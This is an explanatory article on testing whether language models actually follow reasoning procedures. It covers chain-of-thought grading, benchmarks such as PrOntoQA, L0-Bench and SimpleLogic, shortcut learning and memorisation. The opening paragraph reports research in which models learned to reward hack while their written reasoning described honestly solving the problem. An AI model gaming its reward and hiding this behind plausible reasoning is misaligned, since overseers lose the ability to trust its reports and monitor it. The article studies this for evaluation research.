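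Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. Reasoning can also become misleading under a more general penalty for drifting too far from the original model's outputs. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which open models trained with this penalty learned to hack while their reasoning described actually solving the problem.

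These cases involved penalizing models for talking about hacking, which differs from rewarding correct steps. They matter most for tasks that developers also use in training, since testing a model does not train it. For those tasks, scoring only the answer at least puts no direct pressure on the model to make its reasoning look right.

### Ungraded and forbidden reasoning

A test can leave the model's explanation out of the score and still let the model write one. With ungraded reasoning, the model may write any amount before answering, and the grader ignores everything except the answer. With forbidden reasoning, the model must answer immediately. Both setups score only the answer, but they test different abilities.

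Written steps are part of the computation, since later forward passes can use them. On the register item "start at 3, add 4, double, add 9, double", a model that has written "7, 4, 3" only has to double the 3. If it can't write anything down, it has to deal with all four instructions in one pass through a fixed number of layers.

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the content of a model's written reasoning mattered or only the extra processing. Their model's accuracy on the algebra problems was 28% without reasoning and 43% with it. Replacing the reasoning with dots was no better than leaving it out on any of the eight tests, even when the dots were as long as the longest reasoning. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy on almost all of the tests, so the model was apparently using the ordinary meaning of what it had written.

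The text a model writes can help it reach an answer and still describe its method poorly. For example, a model might write "7, 14, 23, 46, so the answer is 6" and add that it dropped the tens digit after every instruction. It used the numbers to reach the answer, but its description is false. Even an accurate list of digits leaves out how the model got from each one to the next. It could get from 4 to 3 by adding 9 and dropping the ten, or by subtracting 1. A model could also write "36 + 59 = 95" as one line of a longer calculation and still find the 95 by the two parallel paths.

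A high score with ungraded reasoning is evidence that the model has a reliable method when it can use its own text as scratch paper, but not that the network could carry out all the steps internally. To test that directly, nocot-bench forbids written reasoning. A model that fails such a test may still have learned the procedure, just as many people can do long division on paper but not in their heads.

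### The case for grading the steps

Grading only the answer discards useful information. On the register item, a model that skips the doublings also gets 6. If it writes "7, 6" on the way, a grader who reads the steps can catch the mistake without needing another item, as answer-only grading would. When the final answer is wrong, the steps can also show where the first error occurred.

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, automated this kind of grading for simple logic puzzles. Their program, PrOntoQA, generates a chain of categories, selects a proof that uses it and translates both into plain English. In one item, the facts include that cats are carnivores, that carnivores are not herbivorous, that carnivores are mammals and that Fae is a cat. The model has to judge whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. Each item has only one proof, which in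 this case is that Fae is a cat, therefore a carnivore, and therefore not herbivorous.

The prompt contains worked examples, so the model writes its reasoning in the same simple sentences. A parser turns each sentence into a logical formula, and a program checks three things:

- whether the step follows from what came before
- whether it takes a single deduction or skips some
- whether it belongs to the proof

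For example, "Fae is a mammal" follows from the facts but does not help answer the question, while "Every carnivore is a cat" does not follow from them.

Saparov and He tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which are now far behind the best models. The models were good at individual deductions but had trouble when several valid steps were available. They sometimes chose a step that led away from the proof and never completed the proof. The answers alone would not have shown that planning was the weak point.

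The same study also supports answer-only scoring. Saparov and He compared the share of right answers with several ways of grading the proofs. The strictest required every deduction to appear separately, so it could mark a model down merely for leaving out an obvious step. Its scores did not match the answer scores well. Measures that allowed a proof to skip steps matched better, and they took this as a sign that the answer score is a good measure of reasoning ability.

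L0-Bench is stricter still. Sun and colleagues asked models to execute short Python programs line by line, using only simple operations such as addition, subtraction and tests of whether two values are equal. The test has four groups of 500 items, averaging 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps. The two scores are the share of runs in which every line is correct and the number of correct steps before the first error. They stop counting at the first error because one mistake can make the rest of the run follow the wrong branch of the program.

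The 20 models tested ranged from almost always right to almost always wrong. The table gives some of the results for a single attempt at each item. A perfect model would average 125.8 steps.

| Model | Average steps before first error | Runs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning first | 118.6 | 95.1% |
| o1 | 122.2 | 92.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning first | 114.0 | 86.1% |
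| GPT-4o | 112.5 | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99.1 | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2 | 6.5% |

The two scores are more informative together than separately. On average, GPT-4o got through most of a run, but it completed only about three quarters of runs without an error. The researchers read its output and found that it often failed near the end by skipping steps.

All the models did worse on longer runs. QwQ-32B, for example, completed more than 95% of the shortest runs but 82% of the longest. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, completing 82% of 246-step runs means making about one mistake in 1,200 steps. A model that almost always applies the rules correctly can therefore still get a low score on long runs.

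### When the trace is the answer

A trace, or step-by-step record of a run, can itself be a single-reference output, but only if the prompt fixes the format and the size of each step so that exactly one trace is correct. L0-Bench asks for the line number at each step and, if a variable changes, its name and new value, all of which are determined by the program and its input. Some models also wrote a long chain of thought before the trace, but L0-Bench graded only the trace. Its scoring is therefore answer-only, with the trace as a very long answer.

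For the register, the only correct answer to "list the digit after each instruction" is 7, 4, 3, 6. "Explain how you got 6" has no reference answer, because the true explanation depends on what happened inside the network. PrOntoQA's written proofs do have a reference and can fairly be graded as proofs, but a correct proof doesn't establish that the model used it to choose between "true" and "false". A tester could investigate that by cutting the proof short or inserting a mistake, as Lanham and colleagues did.

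Requiring a trace rules out more alternative strategies than asking for only the final digit. A program that always prints 6 fails, and so does one that merges the instructions into 4x + 34, because that formula gives only the final digit of the trace. But a model that keeps the whole numbers 7, 14, 23 and 46 can still pass by writing down the last digit of each.

Requiring the model to write out intermediate results also makes the task easier in some ways, because the prompt tells the model which results to find and the model can read the digits it has already written when it works out the next one. A correct trace is therefore good evidence that a model can carry out the steps one at a time in writing, but not that it would have broken the problem into those steps by itself.

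## How do shortcuts produce right answers without the procedure?

A model trained only on items and their answers has to find its own method, which may skip steps of the reference procedure. Experiments have shown four ways this can happen. Something easy to count in the item may predict the answer. The model may have seen parts of the calculation before. It may combine steps in parallel instead of doing them one at a time. Finally, the training format may reveal most of the answer.

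### Features that predict the answer

SimpleLogic is a set of small logic puzzles from *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022). Each puzzle lists some facts about Alice, some if-then rules and a query. For example, the facts might be that Alice is kind and tall, and the rules might be that anyone kind and tall is brave, and that anyone brave is calm. The model has to judge whether the facts and rules prove that Alice is calm. The adjectives come from a fixed list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answer.

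The reference procedure is forward chaining, which finds every rule whose conditions are already proved, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats. In the example, the first round adds "brave" and the second adds "calm", so the puzzle has a depth of 2. The deepest puzzles have a depth of 6.

Zhang and colleagues used BERT, a small transformer that Google released in 2018. To prove that BERT could do the task, they first set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one round of forward chaining. This version solved every puzzle up to depth 10. They then trained ordinary copies of BERT on random puzzles from two samplers, which each supplied 560,000 puzzles for training and testing.

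The rule-priority sampler draws the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, then draws the facts and rules themselves, and then computes the answer by forward chaining. The label-priority sampler first decides at random which adjectives will be true of Alice, then draws facts and rules that agree with those choices. Either sampler can produce any SimpleLogic puzzle, so a model that had learned forward chaining should do well on both. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

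| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on both kinds of puzzle at once didn't solve the problem. The resulting model got 95.6% at depth 6 on new puzzles from the same mixture. When Zhang and colleagues changed the label-priority sampler slightly to allow more alternative proofs, it got 55.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

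One cue BERT had learned to use was the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more conclusions provable but never fewer, so with the same adjectives and facts, a puzzle with more rules is more likely to have the answer "true". Because this follows from logic, the pattern should appear in any sample that hasn't been deliberately corrected for it. Zhang and colleagues found it in both sets of puzzles and in puzzles drawn evenly from all the possibilities. Among the rule-priority puzzles, the answer is "true" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. The exact relationship differs between samplers, so a model that relies on it does worse when the sampler changes.

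To check that BERT was using the number of rules, researchers discarded puzzles until that number no longer predicted the answer, at least for puzzles with up to 80 rules. At depth 6, the BERT trained on the original rule-priority puzzles scored 88.3% on the balanced ones, down from 95.5%. A new copy trained on balanced puzzles scored 68.1% on the label-priority test, compared with 57.3% for the first BERT. The number of rules therefore accounts for only part of the failure. Another clue to the answer is the average number of conditions per rule, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one.

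Removing such clues requires generating many extra puzzles. To balance the number of rules up to 80, the researchers had to generate ten times as many puzzles as they kept, and going up to 110 would have taken more than 100 times as many. Clues also predict the answer better in combination. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 58 rules and an average of between 2.65 and 2.75 conditions per rule (counting a fact as a rule with one condition), 99.1% have the answer "true".

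Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. The evidence is less clear for the copy trained on rule-priority puzzles. It still got 96.0% of the label-priority puzzles right at depth 3, so it may have learned to chain a few rules and relied on statistics beyond that. The copy trained on label-priority puzzles was close to guessing by depth 2. BERT is also far smaller than current models and had to answer in one pass, so its scores are weak evidence about what they can do. But the experiment does establish that a network capable of representing the exact procedure can be trained to near-perfect accuracy without learning it.

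A model can use this kind of shortcut whenever the odds of an answer vary with an easily measured feature of the item. Questions about whether a proof or path exists are especially vulnerable, because extra rules or links can only make one more likely. In the register task with tripling instead of doubling, however, the number of instructions gives no information about the final digit.

### Familiar fragments of a computation

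A model can also get an answer right because it has seen parts of the calculation in training. Suppose a network trains on a million register items, with 12 possible instructions. A starting digit and the first two instructions can combine in 1,440 ways, so the network sees each of these openings about 700 times and could store the resulting digit. A starting digit and ten instructions can combine in about 600 billion ways, so almost any opening of that length in a test will be new. A network that relied on stored openings would do well on short items and badly on long ones.

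Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, looked for this kind of matching in GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks: multiplying multi-digit numbers, solving logic-grid puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two adjacent ones. They drew each calculation as a graph, with a point for every intermediate result and links to it from the results it depends on. A fragment of the graph is one intermediate result and everything that leads to it.

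Without extra training, GPT-4 got 59% of 3-digit by 3-digit multiplications right. After training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering almost every problem up to a certain size, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on held-out problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Training it on written steps led to the same pattern, as did continuing for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, in the hope that the general method would emerge late.

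To test whether the successes came from matching, they counted how often the fragments of each test problem had appeared in training. In both multiplication and the list task, fragments of problems the model got right were significantly more common in training than fragments of problems it got wrong. This correlation has other possible explanations. For example, a multiplication with several zeros has common fragments and is also easy.

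On 4-digit by 2-digit multiplications, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the model's correct final answers followed at least one mistake in its written steps, so it can't have reached those answers by correctly following the steps. Dziri and colleagues suggest that many of the problems and their products appeared in the model's original training text, where intermediate steps are rarer. They could not examine the models' internals to check this.

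Some parts of an answer may also be found with very little of the calculation. The last digit of 47 × 83 must be 1, because 7 × 3 = 21. The first digit must be 3 or 4, because the product lies between 40 × 80 = 3,200 and 50 × 90 = 4,500. Dziri and colleagues calculated how much knowing a few input digits reduces the uncertainty about each output digit, and used this to predict which patterns a model would learn. The models learned these patterns, and often got the first and last digits right when the rest of the product was wrong. These partly correct answers get no credit if the whole product has to match.

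The paper also argues that accuracy must fall exponentially with the number of steps if each step has a fixed chance of error and lucky recoveries are rare. The arithmetic is correct, but its importance depends on the error rate, which has fallen a great deal since 2023, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's long error-free runs in L0-Bench showed. The results for GPT-3 and GPT-4 therefore can't be used to predict how many steps later models can manage. The warning about familiar fragments still applies, because following the procedure and matching fragments would both produce a high score on short items drawn from a small set of pieces.

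### Combining steps in parallel

One kind of shortcut, merging instructions, can be right on every item. A register instruction acts as a table that gives a new digit for each of the ten old ones, so two neighboring instructions can be merged into one table without using the starting digit. In "add 4, double, add 9, double", each pair turns x into the last digit of 2x + 8. Merging the two pairs gives a table that turns x into the last digit of 4x + 4, so a starting digit of 3 gives 6.

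The mergers in each round can happen at the same time, and each round halves the number of tables, so four instructions take two rounds and 100 take seven. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can use this method for any machine with a finite number of states. For T steps, the transformer needs a number of layers proportional to log T, while the step-by-step method would need about T.

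Some machines need even fewer layers. A single layer can find the parity of a string of bits by counting all the ones at once and checking whether the count is odd. Two layers can track a walker in a corridor with a wall at each end, however long the walk. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that the number of layers need not grow with the length of the input if the machine can be broken down into counters that wrap around, like the last digit of a sum, and memory cells that an input can reset. The register is one of these machines. The smallest machine that can't be broken down this way has 60 states, and simulating it with a fixed number of layers would contradict a widely held conjecture about parallel computation.

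These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. To test that, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 different machines. Each network read a sequence of 100 inputs and had to give the machine's state after every input in a single pass. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs at a suitable depth got more than 99% of new sequences right. No network saw more than a million sequences, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so the networks had not just stored the answers. They also can't have been taking one step per layer, because they had at most 16 layers for 100 steps. Training was unstable, and many runs did much worse than the best.

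Pairwise merging is a procedure in its own right if a network carries it out exactly, because it has fixed steps, each round uses the results of the last, and it gives the right answer for every allowed input. Liu and colleagues call such solutions "perfectly valid", and use "shortcut" only to mean that the network has far fewer layers than the task has steps. Exact merging and the reference procedure give the same answer on every test item, so the difference matters only to a tester who wants to know whether the model works through the instructions one at a time.

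The trained networks, however, had learned only part of an exact method. On parity, accuracy fell when the proportion of ones in the test sequences moved away from one half. A network that counts the ones must also learn which counts are odd, and it can learn this only for counts that appear in training. Random strings of 100 bits contain between 35 and 65 ones about 99.8% of the time, so counts such as 20 or 80 almost never appear. Liu and colleagues confirmed that the errors were concentrated on unusual counts. They describe the general problem as a computational shortcut that, when only partly learned, becomes a statistical one.

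A recurrent network, which processes inputs one at a time, stayed perfect on the same tests. So did a transformer that Liu and colleagues trained to write out each state and to pay most attention to recent text. Much larger models still have trouble with modular counting on very long inputs, as in the StateBench tests, though those scores don't show whether the models used a parallel method.

A task allows parallel shortcuts if several steps can be combined into a compact summary before the starting point is known. This is always possible for machines with few states, because a small table can list the end state for each starting state. It is also possible when the steps merge into a short formula, as additions and multiplications do.

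### Training that gives away the answer

A shortcut can also come from the way training presents a correct answer. Language models usually train by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the path-star task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* to show how this can create a shortcut.

A path-star graph has a central starting point with several separate paths leading out. For example, one path might run 7 → 5 → 2 → 8 and the other 7 → 3 → 9 → 4. The prompt lists all the links in random order, followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 8. The correct answer is "7, 5, 2, 8". The easy way to find it is to work backwards from the goal, since only one link leads to 8, only one leads to 2, and so on.

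During training, though, the model rarely has to use the goal. Once it has been shown "7, 5", it can find the one link that starts at 5 and output 2. The same lookup gives 8 after 2. Only the choice between 5 and 3 requires working back from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

The researchers trained small transformers, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network with a different design, on 200,000 examples. The models fitted their training examples perfectly. But on new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path only about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. To test for the cheat, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, which was often wrong. The models followed that path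 to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

The cheat also makes the first choice harder to learn. Finding the first step by working backwards takes several lookups in a row, and a mistake in any of them generally spoils the result. If there are ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, only one of the 10,000 combinations is right, and a nearly correct combination does no better than a bad one. The model could have learned the lookups one at a time from the later tokens, since 2 is one step back from the goal and 5 is two. Once the model predicts those tokens with the cheat, it no longer learns to work backwards from training on them.

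Two changes to training support this explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had models write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, even small ones learned the task. They also replaced the correct earlier tokens with blanks, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This was too hard in most cases, but the models learned to find the path on some of the easier graphs. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to optimization, since a transformer can learn the solution with a simple change to the training objective.

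A model's score on this task depends heavily on the scoring method. In the example with two paths, a model that guesses the first step and looks up the rest would get an average of 3.5 of the 4 numbers right, or 87.5%, if the scorer supplied the correct earlier numbers each time. The same model would score only 50% if it had to produce the whole path by itself and the scorer counted only completely correct answers.

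Later work confirmed the failure but showed that a different training method can avoid it. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with two paths of five points. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data. Training the model to predict the next two tokens at once raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples, even though the finished model still wrote one token at a time. In a simplified two-layer version, the first layer picked out the goal and the second found the point before it, so the model was working backwards.

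Huang and colleagues also tried a tree that branches at every step, so a model can't find the next point by looking it up from the previous one. Ordinary training then improved with more data, but training to predict several tokens at once still worked better in most settings. It also worked better on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in which the model must set each variable to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. Accuracy was 10.40% with ordinary training and 87.47% when the model trained to predict seven tokens at once.

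Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes that the cheat is the whole explanation. Small transformers could learn small path-star graphs with ordinary next-token training after any of several minor changes to the task. One change let the goal be any point on the path instead of always the last, and another varied the length of the paths from item to item. Neither change prevents the cheat. Frydenlund argues that they work because they include easier versions of the problem, so the model can learn to go back one step before it has to go back four. Huang and colleagues' branching tree may help for the same reason, since it contains smaller choices of the same kind.

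None of Frydenlund's methods worked well on larger graphs, and the paper advises against using the task to compare methods for planning. It also rejects the broader conclusion that next-token training can't teach a model to plan. Both sides accept the original result that a model can predict nearly every token of its training answers without learning anything about the one choice that matters.

The risk is greatest when a model must write an answer in the reverse of the order in which it is easiest to work out. The list of register digits "7, 4, 3, 6" doesn't have this problem because each digit depends on the one before it, so showing the model the earlier digits helps it practice the step it is supposed to learn.

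### Why training favors shortcuts

In all these cases the network could, or probably could, have represented an exact solution, but training led it to something else. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains this preference by description length, the number of bits needed to write down a rule.

Suppose a learner always chooses the shortest rule that fits every training item. There are few short rules, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if a short rule that is often wrong fitted thousands of random items. If a rule takes k bits to describe and fits n random training items, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

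error rate on new items ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

If a rule of 1,000 bits fits 100,000 training items, we can be 99% confident that its error rate on new items is below 0.7%, as long as the new items come from the same source as the training items.

The formula does not depend on whether the rule is the intended one. If a shortcut fits the training items and is shorter than the reference procedure, the learner will choose the shortcut and still do well on new items from the same source. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among strings of up to four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts just those two strings fits all the data and may be shorter than one that compares the numbers of zeros and ones, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

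Their main comparison is between two ways of working through nested arithmetic in which every result is reduced to its last digit. For example, add(square(double(2)), 1) gives 4, then 6, then 7. An ordinary chain of thought keeps all the work in one growing text, which still includes the 4 at the final addition. A recursive model opens a separate text for each subproblem and passes back only the answer, so its text for the final addition includes the 6 and the 1 but not the 4.

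More shortcuts are possible when a model can read text beyond the subproblem it is solving. Yang and colleagues prove that if a model reading the full text has learned a rule shorter than any rule that fits the same training answers using only the subproblem's own text, it must get at least one training subproblem right in the full text but wrong when that subproblem appears alone. If the rule gave the same answers from the subproblems alone, it would be shorter than the shortest rule that can do so, which is impossible. With the full text, the model can still be right on every training item and nearly every new item from the same source.

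The result doesn't hold if the training data also includes the isolated subproblems, because a rule that fits all of the data can't be shorter in this way. The learner may still pick a bad rule for another reason, such as a tie. Training also tends to favor simple solutions in real networks, but it doesn't search for the shortest rule, and nobody can measure the description length of the rule a large model has learned. The theory therefore explains the tendency toward shortcuts but doesn't predict which one a given model will use.

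The experiments used small transformers with six layers and about 10 million weights. With enough training, both kinds of model became nearly perfect on new items from the same source. Yang and colleagues then trained them only on calculations whose full written work was at most 595 tokens long, and tested them on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct.

| Length, as a multiple of the training limit | Chain of thought | Recursive model |
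|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1.0–1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 1.5–2.0 | 14.2 | 99.6 |
| 2.0–2.5 | 10.6 | 98.6 |
| 2.5–3.0 | 6.2 | 95.7 |
| 3.0–5.0 | 10.1 | 92.4 |
| Over 5.0 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

The chain-of-thought model's accuracy ends up near 10%, the rate expected from guessing a digit. The recursive model's accuracy declines only on the longest calculations, partly because some of their subproblems are longer than any in training.

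Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data because a low score on longer items doesn't show what the model was doing instead of following the procedure. During training, some signal in the full text always matched the answer, but in the test it no longer did. The shortcut rate is the share of test items on which the model gives the answer that the shortcut predicts.

In one task, the model must raise a hidden result z to the fourth power, add a second number, and keep only the last digit. In training, the second number is always chosen so that the answer equals z. If z is 3, then 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 1, and the second number is 2, so the answer is 3. A model can therefore be right every time during training by copying z. In the test, the second number is random. If it is 7, the correct answer is 8, but copying z still gives 3.

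The next table covers all six constructions, with 300 items in each test. "Before" means the signal still matched the answer, and "after" means the researchers had broken that link. All figures are percentages.

| Planted shortcut | Chain of thought, before | Chain of thought, after | Shortcut rate, after | Recursive model, before | Recursive model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a result from deep in the calculation | 100.0 | 7.0 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 87.3 |
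| Copy a hidden intermediate number | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 90.3 | 86.0 |
| Add the first three internal results | 100.0 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 99.7 | 95.7 |
| Add the last three internal results | 100.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Add the positions of internal results equal to 0 | 100.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Check whether the answer's position is odd or even | 100.0 | 9.7 | 90.3 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

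The shortcut rate reveals much more about these failures than accuracy alone. A model guessing on the new items would match the shortcut about one time in ten where the answer is a digit, and about half the time in the last row, where the answer is true or false. The chain-of-thought model matched it on 70% to 99% of items, which is strong evidence that it had learned something close to the planted rule. However, when the shortcut was to add the last three internal results, at least 19% of the answers fitted neither the shortcut nor the correct calculation.

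In the row for the hidden intermediate number, the chain-of-thought model scored 99.7% and the recursive model 90.3% before the link was broken. Anyone choosing between them on in-distribution accuracy would have picked the chain-of-thought model, which had learned the shortcut.

The planted signals matched the answer on every training item, so the shortcut fit the training data as well as the intended calculation did. Yang and colleagues also left out constructions in which the recursive model had access to the shortcut too, or in which its own text didn't determine the intended answer. The results show that a small transformer will readily learn a simple rule that always works in training, but not how often such rules exist in tasks where nobody has planted one. A tester can measure a shortcut rate only for a shortcut someone has already thought of.

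## How do memorised patterns produce right answers without the procedure?

A memorised pattern is an answer, worked solution or template that a model stored in training and reuses instead of computing. It can replace the whole calculation, whereas a shortcut skips only some steps. Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or their templates in a model's training data. It is common because developers train models on much of the public internet, where many tests are published. Testers usually respond by generating new items, but this works only against some kinds of memorisation.

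### Four things a model can memorize

| What the model has stored | Example from the register task | Does a new random item expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| An item and its answer | "Start at 3, add 4, double, add 9, double" goes with 6 | Yes |
| A worked solution | The same item goes with "7, 4, 3, 6" | Yes |
| A template whose numbers change | "Start at x, add a, double, add b, double" gives the last digit of 4x + 4a + 2b | Not if it fits the template |
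| The generator's whole family of items | A method for everything the generator can write | No |

A memorised worked solution is harder to detect than a memorised answer, because the steps the model writes are also correct. Neither helps the model on an item that wasn't in its training data, but a randomly generated test item may not be new. If each item has four instructions, a million random training items would include about 99% of the possible items, so nearly every test item would already have appeared in training. With 20 instructions, a random item is almost certain to be new.

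Changing only the numbers in a task can't show whether a model has memorised a template. A model that has stored 4x + 4a + 2b gives the right digit for any starting digit and any two additions, but the formula doesn't work if the generator puts the doublings first. The tester therefore has to vary the structure of the items as well as the numbers. Sileo and colleagues do this in some of their Reasoning Core generators, which draw new kinds of actions as well as new starting positions for planning tasks, and new rules for games.

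### When the generator is also training data

When a model has been trained on a generator's output, its training data may have covered everything about a new item except the particular numbers, including the wording, answer format, usual lengths and rules. This is now a practical concern because Reasoning Gym and SynLogic exist mainly for training. In the usual method, a model attempts generated items and receives a reward whenever the scorer accepts its answer.

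Success on new items can still show that such a model has learned a procedure. If there are too many items to store and the test rules out the plausible shortcuts, the model must have some method that works across the family. But the evidence covers only that family. A network that had learned to apply the register's instructions one at a time would have a real procedure, but its table of one-step results would not work for a register that keeps the remainder after division by 7. A model can also rely on any quirk that all the generator's items share, and faults in the public generators make this more likely.

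Sileo and colleagues measured how much training on generated problems helps with other tasks. They continued training SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on ordinary text and instructions. In some runs, they replaced a fifth of this material with problems and answers from one collection of generators. They tested each model on DROP, whose questions about a passage often involve counting or arithmetic, and on the algorithmic tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives average scores over five runs.

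| Generated items in training | DROP | Algorithmic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 41.6 |

Training on Reasoning Gym helped with reading passages but slightly hurt performance on the algorithmic tasks, which are more like the tasks the generators produce. Practice on one set of procedures therefore doesn't reliably carry over to others. The comparison is a little unfair to Reasoning Gym and SynLogic, because they were built for training by reward, whereas this model was trained on the correct answers. The Reasoning Core team had also used other BIG-Bench Hard tasks to guide Reasoning Core's design.

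### Arithmetic in unfamiliar bases

To check whether a model has learned a general procedure or only a familiar version of it, a tester can change the version and keep the procedure. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) made this approach well known in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which included arithmetic in base 9. Addition works as usual, except that a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 48 and 35, we add 8 and 5 to get thirteen, which is one nine plus four, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 is 8, and the answer is 84. A model that falls back on base 10 gives 83. The sum 21 + 34 would be a poor test because it is 55 in both bases. The language models of the time did much worse in unfamiliar bases than in base 10.

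Later models have closed this gap on easy problems. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every number puzzle in an experiment that varied the number base.

Open models still fail to solve some harder problems. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of one to ten digits. Each model had 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. Base-7 multiplication was the hardest, and the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of those problems.

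### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. With a shift of 3, "cab" becomes "fde". The procedure is the same for every shift, but some shifts are much more common in internet text, especially 3 (the Caesar cipher) and 13 (ROT13). McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that a model trained to predict text will do better on tasks and answers that are common in that text, even when rare ones require the same procedure. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 but worse on the others.

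In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) varied both the shift and the text. The table gives the percentage of 25 texts that GPT-4o got entirely right in December 2024.

| Task | Text | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | English words | 100 | 80 | 68 |
| Decoding | Nonsense words | 28 | 40 | 32 |
| Encoding | English words | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoding | Nonsense words | 4 | 0 | 4 |

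The encoding scores are the clearest sign of memorization. GPT-4o wrote no steps when encoding, and it succeeded almost exclusively when it encoded English words with a shift of 3. Musawi and Lu suggest that it had memorized the encoded forms of some English words for that shift. A letter-by-letter procedure would work about as well for other shifts and for nonsense words.

When decoding, GPT-4o listed the letter substitutions before answering. On nonsense words, it then did no better at shift 3 than at the rarer shifts, so it apparently applied the same method to all of them, though not very reliably. English text raised its scores at every shift. Memorized words may explain part of the gain, but a model that has decoded most of an English word can also guess the rest, which it can't do with nonsense words.

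In another condition, Musawi and Lu told the model to write a full table of letter substitutions before its answer. GPT-4o's tables were almost always correct, but on English text it got only 10% of answers right at shift 6 and 2% at shift 9, compared with 80% at shift 3. For the rarer shifts, it could write out the rule but usually failed to apply it. *Strategy-Induct* found that prompts describing a strategy helped more with the less common shifts, possibly because they explained what to do at the end of the alphabet.

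### Reworded problems and rewritten scripts

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to school arithmetic by turning word problems into templates and changing the names and numbers. Models' scores fell when only the numbers changed, and fell further when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. The added clause can expose a model that matches the problem to a familiar template, because the model may then put every number in the problem into the calculation.

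Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LINGOLY-TOO* that problems with changed numbers remain too similar to ones a model has seen. They made more thorough changes to 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives some words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new ones. A model that already knows the language can translate without working out the rules, so the researchers swapped letters in each problem to disguise the language.

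The swaps had to preserve the reasoning needed to solve each problem. In a Turkish problem, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*. A swap could replace one pair of vowels with another but couldn't split a pair, because that would hide the pattern. Two medalists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the new versions and confirmed that the same steps still solved them.

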